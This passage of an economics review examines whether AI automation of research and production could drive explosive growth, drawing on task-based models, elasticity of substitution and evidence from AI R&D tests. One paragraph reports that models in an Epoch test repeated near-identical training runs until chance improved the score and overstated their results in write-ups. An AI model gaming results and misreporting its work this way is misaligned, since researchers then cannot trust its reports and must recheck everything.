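The share of work that people led fell quickly, from at least 99 percent to 74 percent in six months, a rate of about 0.58 a year. With Tadepalli's values for σ and staff growth, an acceleration requires a rate of at least 0.34. But Tadepalli attributes only 46 percent of recent capability growth to software, and 46 percent of 0.58 is 0.27, which is below that threshold. Leading a task under supervision is also easier than doing it alone. This evidence makes rapid automation look less certain than Tadepalli's estimate of capability returns does, though six months of data are limited evidence.

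The share also depends on how the list divides the work. A company that lists debugging as ten tasks and choosing a research direction as one will find more automation than a company that does the reverse. Epoch AI, a research group, listed just over sixty AI research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for automation.

Counts of output have a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), of METR, concludes that coding agents alone at least doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In a simple version of this calculation, where coding is a third of the work and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work (σ) is one, eight times as much code exactly doubles output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

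Tests of whole research projects give much less encouraging results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but its method slowed training, and accounting for that reduced the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

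Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. Researchers therefore had to check everything, which is another task for humans. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still fell short of it, so having the idea was only part of the difficulty.

Epoch's comparison sets a high bar because Epoch chose a method that had already succeeded. Many human teams with the same question and chips would presumably have failed to match it too. A second test avoids this problem but is very small. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that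 most benchmarks miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

AI has improved very fast at some research tasks. According to Anthropic, AI systems could reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they could do so almost every time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

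### Mathematics, software, chips and drugs

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and AI has already solved some of its most famous open problems. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, in December 2026. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so checking it doesn't have to wait for people either.

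This result shows that machines can do some of the hardest thinking in research, but it is weaker evidence about fields where thinking is only part of the work. People had also posed the problem long before, so the model did not have to decide what was worth proving.

Software research could move quickly because AI can write, test and revise a program thousands of times without physical experiments. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, contrasts this with drugs and computer chips, which need physical testing. The contrast matters for forecasts of explosive growth because hardware research supplied two-thirds of the total feedback in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' calculation. If each generation of chips takes two years to test and manufacture, gains from better chips can't feed back into research faster than that.

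Clinical trials would limit how soon each new drug arrives, but not necessarily how many arrive each year. Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop and eight of those are trials. Doing everything else instantly would still leave eight years, so each drug would arrive only 1.5 times as fast. However, if companies had a larger number of promising drugs, they could run more trials at once, as long as they had the money and the patients. After eight years, the number of new drugs each year could therefore rise much more than 1.5-fold.

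Measured speed-ups also differ across fields for reasons other than physical bottlenecks. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggests that AI companies may have spent more on training models for some fields, and that discoveries are easier to track in some fields than in others. Companies may also keep their advances in AI research secret, in which case public evidence understates progress in that field.

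### Choosing what to study

Skill at choosing research questions is harder to test than skill at answering them, because a question's value may not be clear for years. The best evidence concerns a much easier task, choosing the next step in a project. In an experiment at Anthropic, Claude did this at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

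Automation may also change which questions companies want to pursue. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, and so leads to more radical inventions. But it also helps competitors, so each invention earns profits for a shorter time, similar to the faster obsolescence that Ando and colleagues found in manufacturing. Beyond some level of automation, this second effect can outweigh the first, and companies turn to small, safe improvements. Growth need not fall, because these improvements may come often enough to make up for being small.

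The evidence on how AI affects scientists' choice of topics is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 study of the natural sciences by Hao and co-authors, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. Productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI. The study also found that the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 percent, whereas Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold drew researchers towards proteins whose structures had been unknown.

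### What partial automation could change

Slow automation would be enough to keep technology growth near its postwar rate of 1.6 percent a year. With σ at 0.5 and no growth in the number of researchers, machines would have to take over about 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and their capacity would have to keep up. After fifty years, people would still be doing more than a third of the tasks they do now.

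Raising technology growth tenfold and keeping it there would require automating nearly all human tasks within a generation. Research effort would have to rise by about 48 percent a year, and machines would have to take over about 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, people would do 14 percent of today's human tasks after ten years and 2 percent after twenty.

If machines could never do a tenth of those tasks, research effort could rise to at most a hundred times its present level. At the faster pace, machines would take over all the other tasks within about twelve years. Technology would eventually be nearly six times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, but its growth would then slow again unless the number of researchers rose. More intelligent machines would not raise the limit on research effort if the last tenth were trials that have to run for years.

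## Whether slow tasks and limited demand would still hold growth down

If machines did all the research, people would still do much of the work of putting the results to use, such as giving new drugs to patients and installing new equipment. Given estimates of the returns to research for the whole economy, automating all research and nothing else would raise long-run growth in output per person to only about 1.1 percent a year. Much faster growth would also require machines to take over production and people to keep spending on what the machines make.

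### Unlimited output of some tasks

Jones and Tonetti derive a formula for what happens to GDP if machines can suddenly do some tasks without limit and nothing else changes. Let U be the output of those tasks and R the output of all the others. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) below one, GDP is:

Y^(−k) = a × U^(−k) + b × R^(−k), where k = (1 − σ)/σ

The constants a and b reflect how important each group of tasks is. Dividing both sides by Y^(−k) gives:

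1 = a × (U/Y)^(−k) + b × (R/Y)^(−k)

The first term is the percentage by which GDP rises when U rises by 1 percent. In a competitive economy, it is also the share of GDP spent on those tasks. If this share is c, the second term is 1 − c.

Now let U become infinite. Because the exponent is negative, U^(−k) falls to zero and only b × R^(−k) remains, which is 1 − c times the old value of Y^(−k). Solving for GDP gives:

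new GDP / old GDP = (1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of GDP that becomes unlimited | GDP with σ at 0.3 | With σ at 0.5 | With σ at 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 percent (software) | 0.9 percent higher | 2 percent higher | 6 percent higher |
| One-third (work done at a computer) | 19 percent higher | 50 percent higher | 3.4 times as high |
| 95 percent | 3.6 times as high | 20 times as high | 8,000 times as high |

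Jones and Tonetti use half of what the economy pays for labour, or one-third of GDP, as a stand-in for all the work a remote employee could do. If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.3, unlimited amounts of that work would raise GDP by only 19 percent, or about nine years of growth at 2 percent. People pay a lot for this work today because it is scarce. Once it is free, the other two-thirds of the economy limits output.

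The result depends heavily on σ. A value of 0.75 is higher than the estimates Jones and Tonetti use, but those estimates come from past technologies.

The formula also leaves out the investment companies would make with part of the extra output, which would raise GDP further. More importantly, the 2 percent for software covers only what software does now. If cheap programming helps machines take over driving or bookkeeping, those tasks should count too. The formula therefore gives the gain from perfecting a fixed set of tasks, which could be a small part of what AI does.

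Under the same equation, output can fall far more when a task breaks down than it rises when the task is automated. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quotes Jones and Tonetti's result for tasks worth 1 percent of GDP. Making those tasks ten times as productive raises output by less than 1 percent, but making them ten times less productive immediately cuts output by 68 percent. The 68 percent matches a σ of 0.2, and with a σ of 0.3 the loss would be 39 percent. Jones argues that weak links could therefore bring the dangers of AI sooner while delaying its benefits.

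### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

In practice machines keep taking over new tasks, and Jones and Tonetti simulate this process. The economy in their model spends a constant share of its output on research to produce ideas, which get harder to find at roughly the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated. Ideas make people slightly better at their tasks and machines much better at theirs. Companies then give machines more tasks, output rises, and research spending rises with it. Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so machines automate tasks in both at the same pace.

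The simulation figures here come from the March 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, though they issued another in November. The simulations start in 2020, with σ at 0.3. In the first, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, which is Jones and Tonetti's estimate for private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only about 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, income is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth.

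In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2 percent and rises to 6.1 percent in 2030 and 9.6 percent in 2040. By 2040, income is 2.4 times what constant 2 percent growth would have produced.

American growth in the 2020s has been far below 4 percent, so the dates in the second simulation are already wrong. If the whole economy started today to improve like the computer industry, growth would reach nearly 10 percent in the mid-2040s.

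Both simulations have three possible endings, depending on what happens to the last tasks that people do.

| The last human tasks | Growth in the long run | Capital's share of income in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines take over all of them by some date | Explodes | 100 percent |
| Machines never take over 3 percent of tasks | Falls to 0.5 percent a year | Zero |
| The human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero | Reaches 19 percent a year if past patterns continue, or explodes if all machines improve like computers | About 36 percent |

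In the second ending, machine output becomes so plentiful that it costs almost nothing, and all income goes to the people doing the remaining 3 percent of tasks. Growth then depends on how fast people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume they improve by 0.5 percent a year, a number they chose "via introspection". If past patterns continue, the three paths look the same for about 75 years, so the data from that period would not show which ending was coming.

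### How close the model is to a threshold

Whether growth explodes in the third ending depends on how strongly output feeds back into itself:

feedback = r × [human gain + machine gain × (capital's share / labour's share)]

Here r is the returns to research, which Jones and Tonetti put at one-third. The human and machine gains are the percentages by which people and machines improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent. Capital's share measures how much of the economy benefits from better machines. Dividing by labour's share accounts for the extra machines that companies buy as output grows.

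Feedback is about 0.95 if past patterns continue and 2.06 if all machines improve like computers. Above one, growth explodes. Below one, it settles at:

long-run growth per person = population growth × feedback / (1 − feedback)

With the population growing by 1 percent a year, feedback of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year. Feedback of 0.90 would give 9 percent, and anything above one would give explosive growth. Because 0.95 is so close to one, a small change in it would greatly change the long-run forecast, although growth would rise slowly in all these cases.

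Jones and Tonetti also give a rough way to calculate feedback from historical data:

feedback ≈ [human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)] / growth of total output

They use human improvement of 0.5 percent a year, an automation rate of 1.7 percent and total output growth of 3 percent, which gives feedback of roughly one. But the automation rate came from asking ChatGPT about lists of tasks, and a rate of about 1 percent fits some other evidence better. At that rate, feedback would be about 0.64 and long-run growth would settle below 2 percent a year. If the rate of 1.7 percent is right but σ is 0.5, feedback is 1.3 and growth eventually explodes. So plausible changes in two uncertain numbers can turn continued slow growth into an explosion.

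### Objections to using the past

Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that little in the model is specific to AI. In the model, an idea improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the tasks holding them back. The model also has only one kind of idea, so AI cannot speed up AI research in particular. AI may also change the idea production function, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier work.

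The last objection is hard to dismiss, because feedback in the past-patterns case is so close to one that raising r from 0.33 to just over 0.35 would push it above one. The first objection is weaker, because companies have always had a strong incentive to work on their bottlenecks, and the historical automation rate already includes the results. For that objection to hold, AI would have to make research on bottlenecks more effective than it used to be.

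Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", whose numbers can grow much faster than the human workforce. In Jones and Tonetti's model, an AI system that does a person's task already counts as a machine. More digital workers would therefore help only with the tasks they can do, and people would still limit output in the others. But Coey points out that people often use AI to do a task better instead of handing it over. If AI makes nurses and electricians better at the work they keep, human improvement could be well above 0.5 percent a year. Growth would then be reasonable even if machines never take over the last tasks.

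The blog Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about timing. Their data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could have had much effect on them, and their model has a fixed set of tasks with a long tail that is slow to automate. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest case in the version of the paper it discusses. On this view, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between human and machine tasks stops mattering once no essential task needs a person, and shortages of other inputs, such as energy, would then limit growth.

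Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work for decades, such as calming a dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor replies that by about 2030 machines will outdo people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. That reply is partly right, since an economy could build many factories without automating professional sport. But care and teaching are part of GDP, and measured growth depends on them as long as people pay for them.

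The best evidence on how soon robots could automate physical work is Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026). It finds that robots can already do three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. They are cheap enough to compete with people in only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. Each year, robots have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously could not, which is close to Jones and Tonetti's automation rate.

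Given these figures, general-purpose robots seem unlikely to reach competitive prices by 2030. The figures are weaker evidence about 2040, because the forecast assumes that prices follow past trends. Mass production or AI-designed hardware could break those trends, and a robot that can do many jobs spreads its cost over far more hours of work than a single-purpose robot.

Forecasts that automation would replace particular jobs have often been premature. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists than there were then, and they are paid more. Reading scans was only part of their job, and better machines made the rest of it more valuable.

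Another possibility is that σ itself rises when companies reorganise production. A factory that replaces one worker with a machine may still need every other worker, but a factory designed around machines may not need some of the old tasks. Self-service did something like this to retailing. Jones and Tonetti's model allows companies to switch a task from people to machines, but not to eliminate it. But companies spent decades reorganising around computers, and the share of income paid to computers still fell after 2000, so reorganisation did not produce a high σ in that case.

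### Automating production without automating research

If machines could do all the work of production, growth would rise even without automated research. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the theory and conclude that this result is robust, while the effect of automating research alone is uncertain. Their simplest case is:

output = A × machines + B × people

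A is how much one machine produces in a year, measured in machines. Once machines greatly outnumber people, the second term hardly matters. As long as A stays constant, growth is:

growth of output = share of output invested × A − share of machines that wear out

Suppose a machine produces enough in a year to pay for one more machine, the economy invests 20 percent of its output, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. Output then grows by 15 percent a year, even with no new ideas. If better technology also raises each machine's output by 3 percent a year, growth keeps accelerating. After twenty years, the number of machines grows by about 31 percent a year and total output by about 34 percent.

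However, full automation of production would not be enough for fast growth if machines were expensive. Capital today is worth about two and a half years of output, so a dollar of capital goes with about 40 cents of output a year. With A at 0.4, growth in the example would start at 3 percent and speed up only as research or mass production made the machines cheaper.

Limited natural resources would slow this growth, but perhaps not by much. If land and other resources take a fixed 5 percent of income and machines earn the rest, Trammell and Korinek's formula gives:

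long-run growth = growth of technology / 0.05

If machines did all the work and natural resources took 5 percent of income, technology growth of 1 percent a year would support output growth of 20 percent a year. With capital's share of income at a third, as in the past, the same technology growth supports output growth of only 1.5 percent. The 5 percent is a generous allowance, since resources currently take less than that and their share is not noticeably rising. But if machines could not easily substitute for resources, the resource share would rise as machines multiplied, and scarce resources would eventually stop growth.

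If production were only partly automated, machines might build other machines without help while people remained essential for the goods and services that households buy. The stock of machines could then grow explosively without raising consumption much. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between machines and people in consumer industries were one, and machines had a one-third share there, 15 percent annual growth in the stock of machines would raise consumption by 5 percent a year. If σ were below one, consumption would soon approach a ceiling that can be calculated from the formula for unlimited output.

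Trammell and Korinek think full automation is likely to come eventually, even if machines improve slowly. As long as a machine can do a job at some price, rising wages will one day make the machine worth buying. This is an argument against the scenario in which machines never take over the last 3 percent of tasks, but it doesn't apply to work that customers want only from a person.

### Restrepo's essential and inessential work

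Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) considers an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which is necessary for continued growth, and supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, companies automate all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work because the computing power has better uses.

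Total output is then the sum of one part proportional to computing power and another proportional to the number of workers, as in Trammell and Korinek's equation. Growth depends on how fast computing power expands, and people who keep working do not slow it down. Their wages approach the cost of the computing power that could replace them, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

People keep working in both Restrepo's economy and Jones and Tonetti's second ending. Their work is inessential in Restrepo's economy, so growth is fast and they earn a tiny share of income. In Jones and Tonetti's ending it is essential, so growth is slow and they earn nearly all the income. The number of people with jobs is therefore a poor guide to whether weak links are holding growth down, and workers' share of income is a much better one.

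### Services people want from people

Some work may stay with people because customers prefer it that way. Anton Korinek's suggestions, reported in Trammell and Korinek, are childcare and other services that depend on human connection, sport and the arts, religious services, and oversight of AI. Services already take a growing share of spending as people get richer. If customers treat a human carer and a machine-made product as poor substitutes, their preference creates a weak link that better machines cannot remove.

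This argument is central to *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026). Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to grow explosively but think annual economic growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think it would require fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on what machines make, enough customers and investment, no destructive cyberattacks, and explosive progress from automated research. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. Growth of 4.7 percent a year would double income in 15 years.

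An example shows how the second condition could fail. Suppose services from people initially take 20 percent of spending, and a constant number of people supply a constant amount of them. Machines make everything else, their output grows by 20 percent a year, and σ between the two kinds of product is 0.5.

| | Start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-made output (start = 100) | 100 | 619 | 3,834 |
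| Human services' share of spending, % | 20 | 61 | 91 |
| GDP growth over the next year, % | 15.4 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| GDP, with industry weights updated every year (start = 100) | 100 | 304 | 453 |
| GDP at the starting prices (start = 100) | 100 | 515 | 3,087 |

After twenty years, people have 38 times as many machine-made goods, but GDP is only 4.5 times as high. An hour of human care then costs about 1,500 times as much, relative to machine-made goods, as it did at the start. GDP can never exceed five times its starting level, according to the formula for unlimited output with c at 80 percent and σ at 0.5.

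GDP would rise 31-fold if everything were valued at the original prices, but official statistics, which use weights updated every year, would show a rise much closer to 4.5-fold. The lower figure is the better guide to living standards here because people who already have 38 times as many machine-made goods place little value on one more.

The slowdown comes late in this example. GDP grows by nearly 12 percent a year on average over the first ten years, so a preference for human services would not prevent a decade of double-digit growth. But if human services start at 60 percent of spending, GDP would rise by only half in ten years, or 4.2 percent a year, which is close to Moll and Imas's baseline. Their case is therefore strongest if most of what people buy already depends on human work that machines won't soon replace.

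The preference for people may also be weaker than it looks. If σ between human and machine-made products is 2 instead of 0.5, GDP in the original example rises 27-fold in twenty years, and human services shrink to 4 percent of spending. Nobody knows the true value of σ, because customers have rarely had a good machine alternative to a nurse or a teacher. Horses and sailing boats are a partial guide. Trammell and Korinek note that people still spend substantial amounts on both, though horses and boats once did a much larger share of transport work. A lasting market for human services is compatible with fast growth if it takes a small share of total spending.

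### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching acceleration

If machines were about to overcome these limits, signs should appear in the national accounts. William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), using American data from before the recent advances in AI. The tests assume that growth can accelerate without limit only if computers and other information technology are good substitutes for everything else. If they are, their share of the economy should rise as they get cheaper.

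| What to measure | Sign of an approaching acceleration | Nordhaus's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer spending | Moves towards goods whose prices fall fastest | No |
| Productivity | Grows faster and faster | No |
| Capital relative to output | Rises at an increasing rate | No |
| Wages | Grow faster and faster | No |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100 percent | Yes, slowly |
| Information technology's share of capital | Rises towards 100 percent | Yes, slowly |

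Nordhaus concluded that an acceleration was not near. Even the two positive trends were so slow that they would not produce one until about the end of this century or later.

Recent data also show that growth in output per hour has returned to about its long-run average but has not exceeded it. In 2025, companies used hardly any more capital per unit of output than in 2024.

Labour's share of income has fallen further. In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income (all income earned in producing GDP), according to the International Business Times's *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The year is on course to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929.

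Labour's share of income has fallen to a record low, but this is weak evidence that growth is about to take off. High profits from market power would also lower labour's share, and so would automation that has run slightly ahead of improvements in machines. Capital's share in private business rose after 2000, while growth was mostly slow. At that rate of increase, capital's share would take about another century to reach 80 percent.

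Nordhaus's tests would probably miss the beginning of an acceleration led by AI research. In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' scenario, software could improve very quickly while it is still a small part of GDP, so the national accounts would hardly change until machines had taken over a noticeable share of other work. A sustained rise in productivity growth together with a falling labour share would be much stronger evidence than either alone. If weak links were still holding the economy back, rapid improvements in machines would tend to raise labour's share.
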